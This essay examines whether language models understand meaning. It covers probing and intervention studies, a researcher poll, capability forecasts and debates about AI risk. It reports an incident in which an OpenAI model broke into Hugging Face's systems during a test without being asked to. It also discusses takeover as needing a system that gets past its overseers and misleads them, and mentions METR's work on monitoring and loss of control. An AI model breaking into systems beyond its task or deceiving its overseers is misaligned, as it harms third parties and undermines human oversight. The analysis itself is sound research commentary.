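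### Looking inside a model

Test scores do not show how a model arrived at its answers. To find out, researchers examine its activations, the numbers the network computes internally as it processes text. They mainly use two methods, probing and intervention.

A probe is a small separate program trained to detect a property from a model's activations. A linear probe computes w·x + b, where x is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights and b is a learned constant. If the result is positive, the probe classifies the property as present. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), gives two reasons for caution. A powerful probe may compute the property on its own, and even a simple one may find information that the model never uses.

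A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. To test for this, researchers intervene on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, and check whether the output changes as it should if the model uses what the probe found. This requires access to those numbers, so most such studies use small models, except for studies that AI companies run on their own models.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue from such findings that LLMs can have three kinds of understanding. They take understanding to consist in grasping connections:

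- Conceptual understanding connects the different appearances and descriptions of one thing.
- State-of-the-world understanding connects things with one another in facts, and keeps track of the facts as they change.
- Principled understanding connects many facts through one rule.

This definition makes their conclusion easier to reach, because it does not require the link to the world that Bender and Koller insist on.

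In 2021, Abdou and colleagues found that models trained only on text represent colour words in an arrangement similar to that of human colour perception. Models can learn this arrangement from text because people often write about which colours are alike. But the arrangement alone does not show which colour the word "red" refers to.

In 2022, Patel and Pavlick tested whether a few examples could supply such links. They showed GPT-3 some direction words, such as "left" and "north", in a small text grid. GPT-3 then handled direction words that the examples had not covered, even when the researchers rotated the whole grid. It failed when they scrambled which word went with which direction. This supports Piantadosi and Hill's suggestion that a few links may be enough. However, because the grid was text, the examples linked the words only to other symbols.

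In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activation in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, that was strongest when the model was given text about the Golden Gate Bridge, in any of several languages, or a picture of it. When they fixed this pattern at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The intervention shows that the pattern affects what the model writes. But Claude 3 Sonnet also takes in images, so it is not the text-only kind of system Bender and Koller had in mind.

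**State-of-the-world understanding.** The best-known case is Othello-GPT, a small model that Li and colleagues trained in 2023 on transcripts of Othello games. Players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, so a list of moves does not directly show who holds each square.

Othello-GPT learned to predict legal moves without being given the board or the rules. When Li and colleagues left out of the training data all games that began with one particular opening move, a quarter of all possible games, the model still predicted legal moves in those games. Their probes identified the state of the squares from the model's activations with an error rate as low as 1.7%. When they changed the activations to represent a black disc as white, the model predicted moves that were legal only on the altered board.

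These probes were nonlinear, so they might have computed the board state themselves. Nanda and colleagues then showed that linear probes, which can compute very little, also recover the board almost perfectly when they are trained to classify pieces as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white.

Together, the probes and interventions are good evidence that predicting a text can lead a model to represent the situation the text describes. But Othello is a closed world with simple rules, and the model seemed to rely less on its representation of the board towards the end of a game, when rules of thumb may be enough.

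**Principled understanding.** Nanda and colleagues also trained a very small network on addition where numbers start again from zero at 113, as the hours on a clock start again after 12. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which becomes 13. At first the network memorised its training examples and failed on new sums. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%.

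Nanda and colleagues worked out how it did this. The network turns each number into an angle, adds the angles for the two numbers a and b, and gives each possible answer c a score that depends on

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113),

summed over five values of k. The cosine is 1 when c is the right answer. Take k = 1 and k = 40 as an illustration. With k = 1, the right answer 13 scores 1, but its neighbour 12 scores 0.998, which is hard to tell apart. With k = 40, 12 scores only −0.61, but 30 scores 0.994. When we add the two scores, 13 gets 2, 30 gets 1.58 and 12 gets 0.39, so the right answer stands out.

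This single compact method covers every case, and interventions confirmed that the network relied on it. However, the network did only this kind of addition, and it switched from memorising to this method only when training penalised large weights, which favours simple solutions. An LLM learns millions of things at once, so it may not learn methods this compact.

### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

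Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a model can take the step from Kepler to Newton that Mitchell and Krakauer use as their example of understanding. They simulated planets in ten million solar systems and trained a transformer, the type of network used in LLMs, to predict the planets' positions. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

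To test whether the model had learned Newton's law, under which the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², the researchers trained it further on examples of the true forces. They then searched for a formula that matched the forces it predicted. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none of them correct. In one, the force varied with cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. For a comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found the correct law every time.

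The test gives a model only a little data, so how it fills in the rest reveals what it assumes. Vafa and colleagues applied this test to Othello. They gave each board position a random label, trained models on a few examples, and checked whether different sequences of moves leading to the same board received the same label. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer that had already learned to predict Othello moves scored 0.703, and one without that training scored 0.708. The model already trained on Othello moves was worse at telling different boards apart, scoring 0.624 against 0.843. It tended to treat boards alike if they allowed the same next moves.

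Probes and interventions on Othello-GPT show that the model represents the board and uses this representation to choose moves. The test by Vafa and colleagues is consistent with those results, but shows that a model may still not rely on the board when it learns a new task. Mitchell and Krakauer consider being able to use a concept for new purposes a large part of understanding, so by their standard this is a serious shortcoming.

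In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace the failure with orbits to the model's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each as a separate symbol, so the model had to learn from scratch which positions were close together. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it could not work out gravity. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that small errors did not build up. Their model then fitted ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it developed internal representations of Newton's forces.

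Liu and colleagues showed that a transformer can learn the law by predicting positions. But they chose the restriction because they knew that in Newton's theory the next position depends only on the last few, which Newton had to discover for himself.

The training data also matter. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues studied models trained on taxi rides in Manhattan. The models predicted the next turn almost perfectly, but did badly after unusual detours, and the street map implied by their predictions contained impossible streets. In the same study, an Othello model trained on random games passed similar tests of consistency, while one trained on championship games failed. Van Duijn and colleagues suggest that random games force a model to learn the whole structure, whereas sensible players and taxi drivers leave much of it unexplored. If this is right, LLMs should have better models of things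 people describe in many different ways than of things they describe in only a few standard ways.

All these networks learned from a single kind of data, while LLMs are also trained on physics textbooks and descriptions of Manhattan. Some of the best evidence for an internal model in a deployed LLM comes from a 2025 study of rhyming couplets, in which researchers at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents possible rhyme words for the second line before it begins to write that line. When they suppressed the planned word or inserted another, the line changed. This is also evidence that LLMs have something like the intentions that Hattiangadi and Schoubye say they lack. However, it covers only one line of verse and does not show that the model can plan actions in the world.

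### Many mechanisms at once

Beckmann and Queloz conclude that LLMs can reach all three kinds of understanding, but in an unfamiliar way. People who know how to add usually use one procedure, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using several mechanisms in parallel. One produces an estimate of around 92, another produces the last two digits, 95, and another produces the last digit, 5. Together they give the answer 95. Beckmann and Queloz call this a "motley mix" of memorised text, rules of thumb and general methods, which all contribute to the same answer with little central control.

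This is at best a partial success by Mitchell and Krakauer's criterion. LLMs need vast amounts of data, and although they sometimes learn a simple rule, they keep cruder methods alongside it. Beckmann and Queloz agree that people also rely on rules of thumb, but think that people can override them and look for simpler explanations that cover more facts. Beckmann and Queloz still call what LLMs do understanding, and Mitchell and Krakauer's third question leaves open the possibility that it is a new, nonhuman kind.

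This mixture of mechanisms makes it harder to rely on a model's past success, because we can't tell from a correct answer which mechanisms produced it. Researchers have found a mechanism in LLMs that correctly handles an argument's logical form, but mechanisms that respond to the argument's content can override it. When they do, the model is less likely to accept a valid argument with absurd premises, such as that all apples are vegetation and all vegetation is an institution, than one of the same form about apples and fruit. People make this mistake too, though they can learn to set the content aside and check the form.

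## What the dispute means for capability forecasts and risk arguments

In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) polled researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the part of computer science that deals with human language. Of those who took a side, 51% agreed that some "generative model trained only on text, given enough data and computational resources ...".

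The 480 respondents cited in Mitchell and Krakauer's survey article are everyone who completed the poll. The 51% figure covers only the 327 who had recently co-authored at least two papers in the field's main venues, about 5% of the researchers who met that condition.

The statement is about what is possible, so someone could agree with it and still think no existing model understood anything. Michael and colleagues also left "understand" undefined and asked respondents to use the word as they thought the field should. Two respondents could therefore agree on every fact about language models and still give opposite answers.

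Agreement rose to 67% for models that also learn from images or other sensory data, which suggests that some respondents shared Bender and Koller's view that text lacks something. Only 36% thought that text-only tests could measure understanding. Some respondents apparently believed that a model could learn to understand from text alone, but that text-only tests couldn't measure its understanding.

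The narrow majority also depends on who answered. In the United States 61% agreed, compared with 31% in Europe. Americans made up 58% of respondents but only 35% of the members of the field's main association. If Americans had made up 35% of respondents, and everyone else had answered as the non-American respondents did, agreement would have been roughly 45%. A poll like this can show that the question divides the field, but a majority of one or two points is not evidence for either side.

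In the poll, people who thought a text-only model could understand language were also more likely to see recent progress as a significant step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI as capable as people across most tasks. The correlation was 0.42, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Many researchers evidently let their view of meaning inform their forecasts, or the other way round.

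### Predictions and the record

Bender and Koller's central prediction was that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. They did not say how sensitive the test must be, so whenever a model passes one, a defender of the prediction can say it was too easy. The essay *To Dissect an Octopus* points out that they offered the bear and the catapult as illustrations. They started from the octopus's lack of meaning and inferred that he would fail, rather than using his failure as proof that he lacked it. If a text-only model gave excellent advice about bears, they could conclude that such advice does not require meaning.

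In "Climbing towards NLU" (2020), Bender and Koller argued that no pure language model could add three and five. GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained only to predict text, disproved this within the year by adding two-digit numbers almost perfectly.

In 2022 the philosopher Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in *AI and the limits of language* that a system that learns from language alone can learn only what language is able to convey. They described language as a compressed and limited way to represent the world, which works well for objects, properties and the relations between them, but badly for irregular shapes, motion, or the movements needed to surf a wave. In their view, people can communicate with so little information because they share a great deal of knowledge that they never put into words.

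Browning and LeCun accepted that LLMs understand some things. They thought that predicting text forces a model to learn real skills, such as explaining a joke or solving a word problem. But they compared LLMs to students who use jargon without knowing what they are talking about, and wrote that these systems are "doomed to a shallow understanding". In their view, a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence, however long it was trained.

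They said, for example, that LLMs could explain long division but not do it, had "the attention span and memory of roughly a paragraph", and were far from having a coherent view of the world.

These limits did not last. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. A system that became incoherent after a paragraph could hardly complete these tasks. Most of them involve software, and their answers can be checked.

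Models do worse on tasks where someone has to judge the result. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The research group Epoch AI got a similar result when it gave models tasks from its own work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded them as it would grade its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the best two models scored 65% on average. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 82%. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models in that round met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. On research tasks,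 the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

Browning and LeCun could call this shallow understanding. It does resemble their student, and the long-division example was meant to illustrate a gap between explaining a concept and using it, which Mancoridis and colleagues later found. But Browning and LeCun's theory predicts that models should be weakest where knowledge is hard to put into words, such as in handling objects. Designing a test and judging an argument are largely verbal tasks, so the theory does not predict that models would be weakest at them.

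Another explanation fits the pattern at least as well. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. This works best when a computer can check each answer, and nobody has an automatic check for whether a research idea is worth pursuing. If this is the main reason for the gap, better ways of grading such work should narrow it, even if models have no bodies or senses.

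LeCun still holds to his larger prediction. In April 2026 he told an audience that LLMs are not the future of AI and "fool us into thinking they are smart", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). Success at software tasks cannot refute a claim about human-like intelligence as a whole, especially if that includes skill in the physical world. But it does show that a system can lack much of what people know and still complete work that would take a skilled person more than a day.

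People who expect rapid progress have also misjudged it, so believing that models understand, or ignoring the question, does not guarantee a good forecast. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40. By March a new model had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, up from about five, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the forecast much too conservative. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to Cotra's original guess, but METR had changed its tasks by then, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable.

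### Why the argument sets no ceiling

These successes don't refute the claim that meaning can't be learned from form alone, because the successful systems learned from more than form. Many of them take in images as well as text. During training, people rated their answers, and programs tested their code or checked their proofs. From the start, Bender and Koller exempted systems that had such extra information.

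A coding model trained by reinforcement learning, for example, gets the information that Bender and Koller's Java test withheld. It writes a program, a computer runs it, and the result affects what the model learns. The model then has some evidence about meaning as they define it, which here is the relation between the code and what the code does.

But if the argument does not apply to these systems, it cannot establish a limit on what they will achieve. Someone who says that LLMs will never do a certain job because they only know form has to show that the job requires something that images, ratings and checked results cannot supply. The octopus argument does not address this. Even for a model trained only on text, they would have to show that the job requires a link between words and things, which adding three and five evidently did not.

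Critics sometimes reply that the later training changes nothing fundamental. Bender writes in *Artificial Intelligence*, a January 2026 encyclopedia article, that today's chatbots are still "only manipulating linguistic form". This claim goes further than the 2020 paper, and that paper's octopus thought experiment cannot support it, because nobody rated the octopus's replies or showed it the objects being discussed.

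### Rogue machines or careless companies

The dispute over meaning does not separate people who fear advanced AI from people who don't. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned that AI could escape human control, praised the octopus paper in 2020. In the 2022 poll, 36% of respondents found it plausible that decisions by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Their answers on this question had little to do with their views on understanding. The correlation between the two was at most about 0.28, since it is not among the twenty strongest correlations between answers on different topics that Michael and colleagues list.

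Bender and Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote the stochastic parrots paper, hold that chatbots do not understand what they produce and that talk of rogue AI protects the companies that build the chatbots. An article by Bender describes how officials and firms use software to avoid responsibility. In September 2025, for example, Albania's prime minister announced that a chatbot called Diella would count as a cabinet minister and decide on public contracts. Bender argues that if these decisions need judgement, the people elected to make them are avoiding their duty.

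Gebru applied the same argument to a widely reported incident in which an OpenAI model broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. In an October 2026 interview with the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻, *专访｜“随机鹦鹉”论文作者、谷歌前AI伦理负责人格布鲁* (2026), she said that researchers had trained the model to exploit software weaknesses and that it did what they had trained it to do. In her view, the real failure was that they had not isolated the test from the internet, and the story of an all-powerful machine on the loose advertises the product and hides the company's incompetence. She told Duran (2026), in *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, that such stories also imply that the right people must control the technology, by which the companies mean themselves.

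Her point about responsibility is good, but it does not depend on whether the model understands anything. A company that fails to isolate a dangerous test is to blame either way, just as a zoo is to blame for leaving a tiger's cage open regardless of what the tiger understands.

For the same reason, a lack of understanding does not make rogue behaviour impossible. By Gebru's own account, a system that did not understand what it was doing broke into another company's computers without anyone asking it to attack that company. Someone who refuses to call this "rogue" can still want to know how often it will happen and how much damage a more capable system could do.

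The claim that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms is about public attention, and it could be true even if catastrophe were likely. The 2022 poll offers a little evidence against a simple trade-off between the two concerns. Women (46%) and members of underrepresented minorities (53%) were more likely than other respondents to find an AI catastrophe plausible. Michael and colleagues suggest that the harm AI already does to these groups may have made them more pessimistic about its future effects.

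### Trusting a brittle system

Mitchell and Krakauer see a different danger, in relying on machines that lack understanding. They write that how well machines understand the world affects how far we can trust them to drive cars, diagnose diseases or care for the elderly. They see unpredictable errors and a failure to cope with new situations as signs that a system lacks understanding. People may not notice these weaknesses, because they readily attribute understanding to anything that uses language fluently.

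Gebru's interviewer raised such a case. According to American press reports, a military AI system identified a merchant ship as carrying nuclear material, and US forces were preparing to board it when an officer discovered that the report was AI-generated and wrong. Gebru took this as proof that LLMs are still stochastic parrots. The incident is better evidence that somebody trusted a report without checking it, since human analysts who understand what a ship is have also made grave mistakes.

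Weak understanding plausibly leads to unreliable behaviour, and the experiments on taxi routes and orbits support this. Models that predicted almost perfectly in familiar situations did badly when the situation or the task changed. But a system that rarely fails doesn't necessarily understand. Nor is a system that understands necessarily safe to rely on, since it could use its understanding of people to deceive them.

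The errors have also changed since Mitchell and Krakauer wrote. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, thinks the latest models still fall well behind people in parts of many tasks, but no longer mainly because of simple mistakes or invented facts. This could make misplaced trust more of a problem. Suppose a system makes a mistake in one report out of 20, so its users check every report and catch them all. If the rate falls to one in 1,000 and they stop checking, more mistakes get through than before. Epoch's finding that models prefer their own output to better human work suggests that having the model check its own reports would not easily solve this.

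### Understanding as a reason for alarm

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, thinks LLMs do understand and finds this alarming. In a telephone call just after the award, published in Nobel Prize Outreach's *Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), he hoped the prize would make him more credible "when I say these things really do understand what they're saying". He also spoke of the threat of AI "getting out of control and taking over", and said the next few years would be critical for finding out whether anyone can deal with it.

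In CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI understanding*, Hinton connects his belief that chatbots understand with his belief that AI is dangerous. He says one of two things that made him realise the danger was that Google's chatbots could explain why a joke was funny. He had always treated this ability as a criterion of real understanding, because getting a joke requires understanding a lot of other things.

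Browning and LeCun also accepted that a model can learn to explain jokes by predicting text, but they called its understanding shallow. Hinton's argument depends on whether this skill carries over to other tasks. If a model that can explain jokes can also learn to write software and plan a project, powerful AI is closer than it seemed, whether or not the explanations showed real understanding.

Even so, powerful AI would not necessarily try to take over. A takeover also requires a system that pursues aims its developers did not intend, has the means to act on them, and can get past the people who would stop it. Understanding might help a system get past people, because knowing how they think would let it mislead them better. It could also reduce the danger of misunderstood instructions. For example, a system told to stop customer complaints should know that its operators don't want it to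 disconnect the telephones. But a system can know what people want without being disposed to do it, and the debate about meaning does not show how to get from the first to the second.

### Judging systems by what they do

One can also leave out the word "understanding" and ask what a system can do, how it tends to behave and how well people can control it. METR takes this approach, although it does not present it as a position in the debate over meaning. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) sets out a plan to assess the risk that people lose control of the most advanced AI systems. The plan includes finding "better predictors of capabilities which could lead to loss of control" and measuring how well automated monitoring of AI systems works.

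On this approach, the disagreement between Hinton and Bender matters only where it leads to different predictions about behaviour. An AI that could do most of the work of improving AI would raise the same concerns about speed and control even if none of its words meant anything. METR has tried to measure how close such an AI is. Newsroom America reports that a November 2026 METR study found that AI might be about doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic.

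Gebru rejects evidence of this kind. She wants companies to publish their data and code so that independent researchers can test their claims, and she doubts METR's independence because, she says, it shares funders with Anthropic. The study itself lends some support to her demand for openness, since outsiders cannot judge a system by behavior they are not allowed to see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations.

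Nobody can test a system in every situation it will meet, so anyone who relies on an LLM for a new kind of task has to guess how it will behave. That guess should depend on whether the model's past successes came from shortcuts or from a representation of the situation that still works when the details change. Having such a representation is much of what Mitchell and Krakauer mean by understanding. METR's test results therefore can't support conclusions about untested cases without some account of what goes on inside the model.
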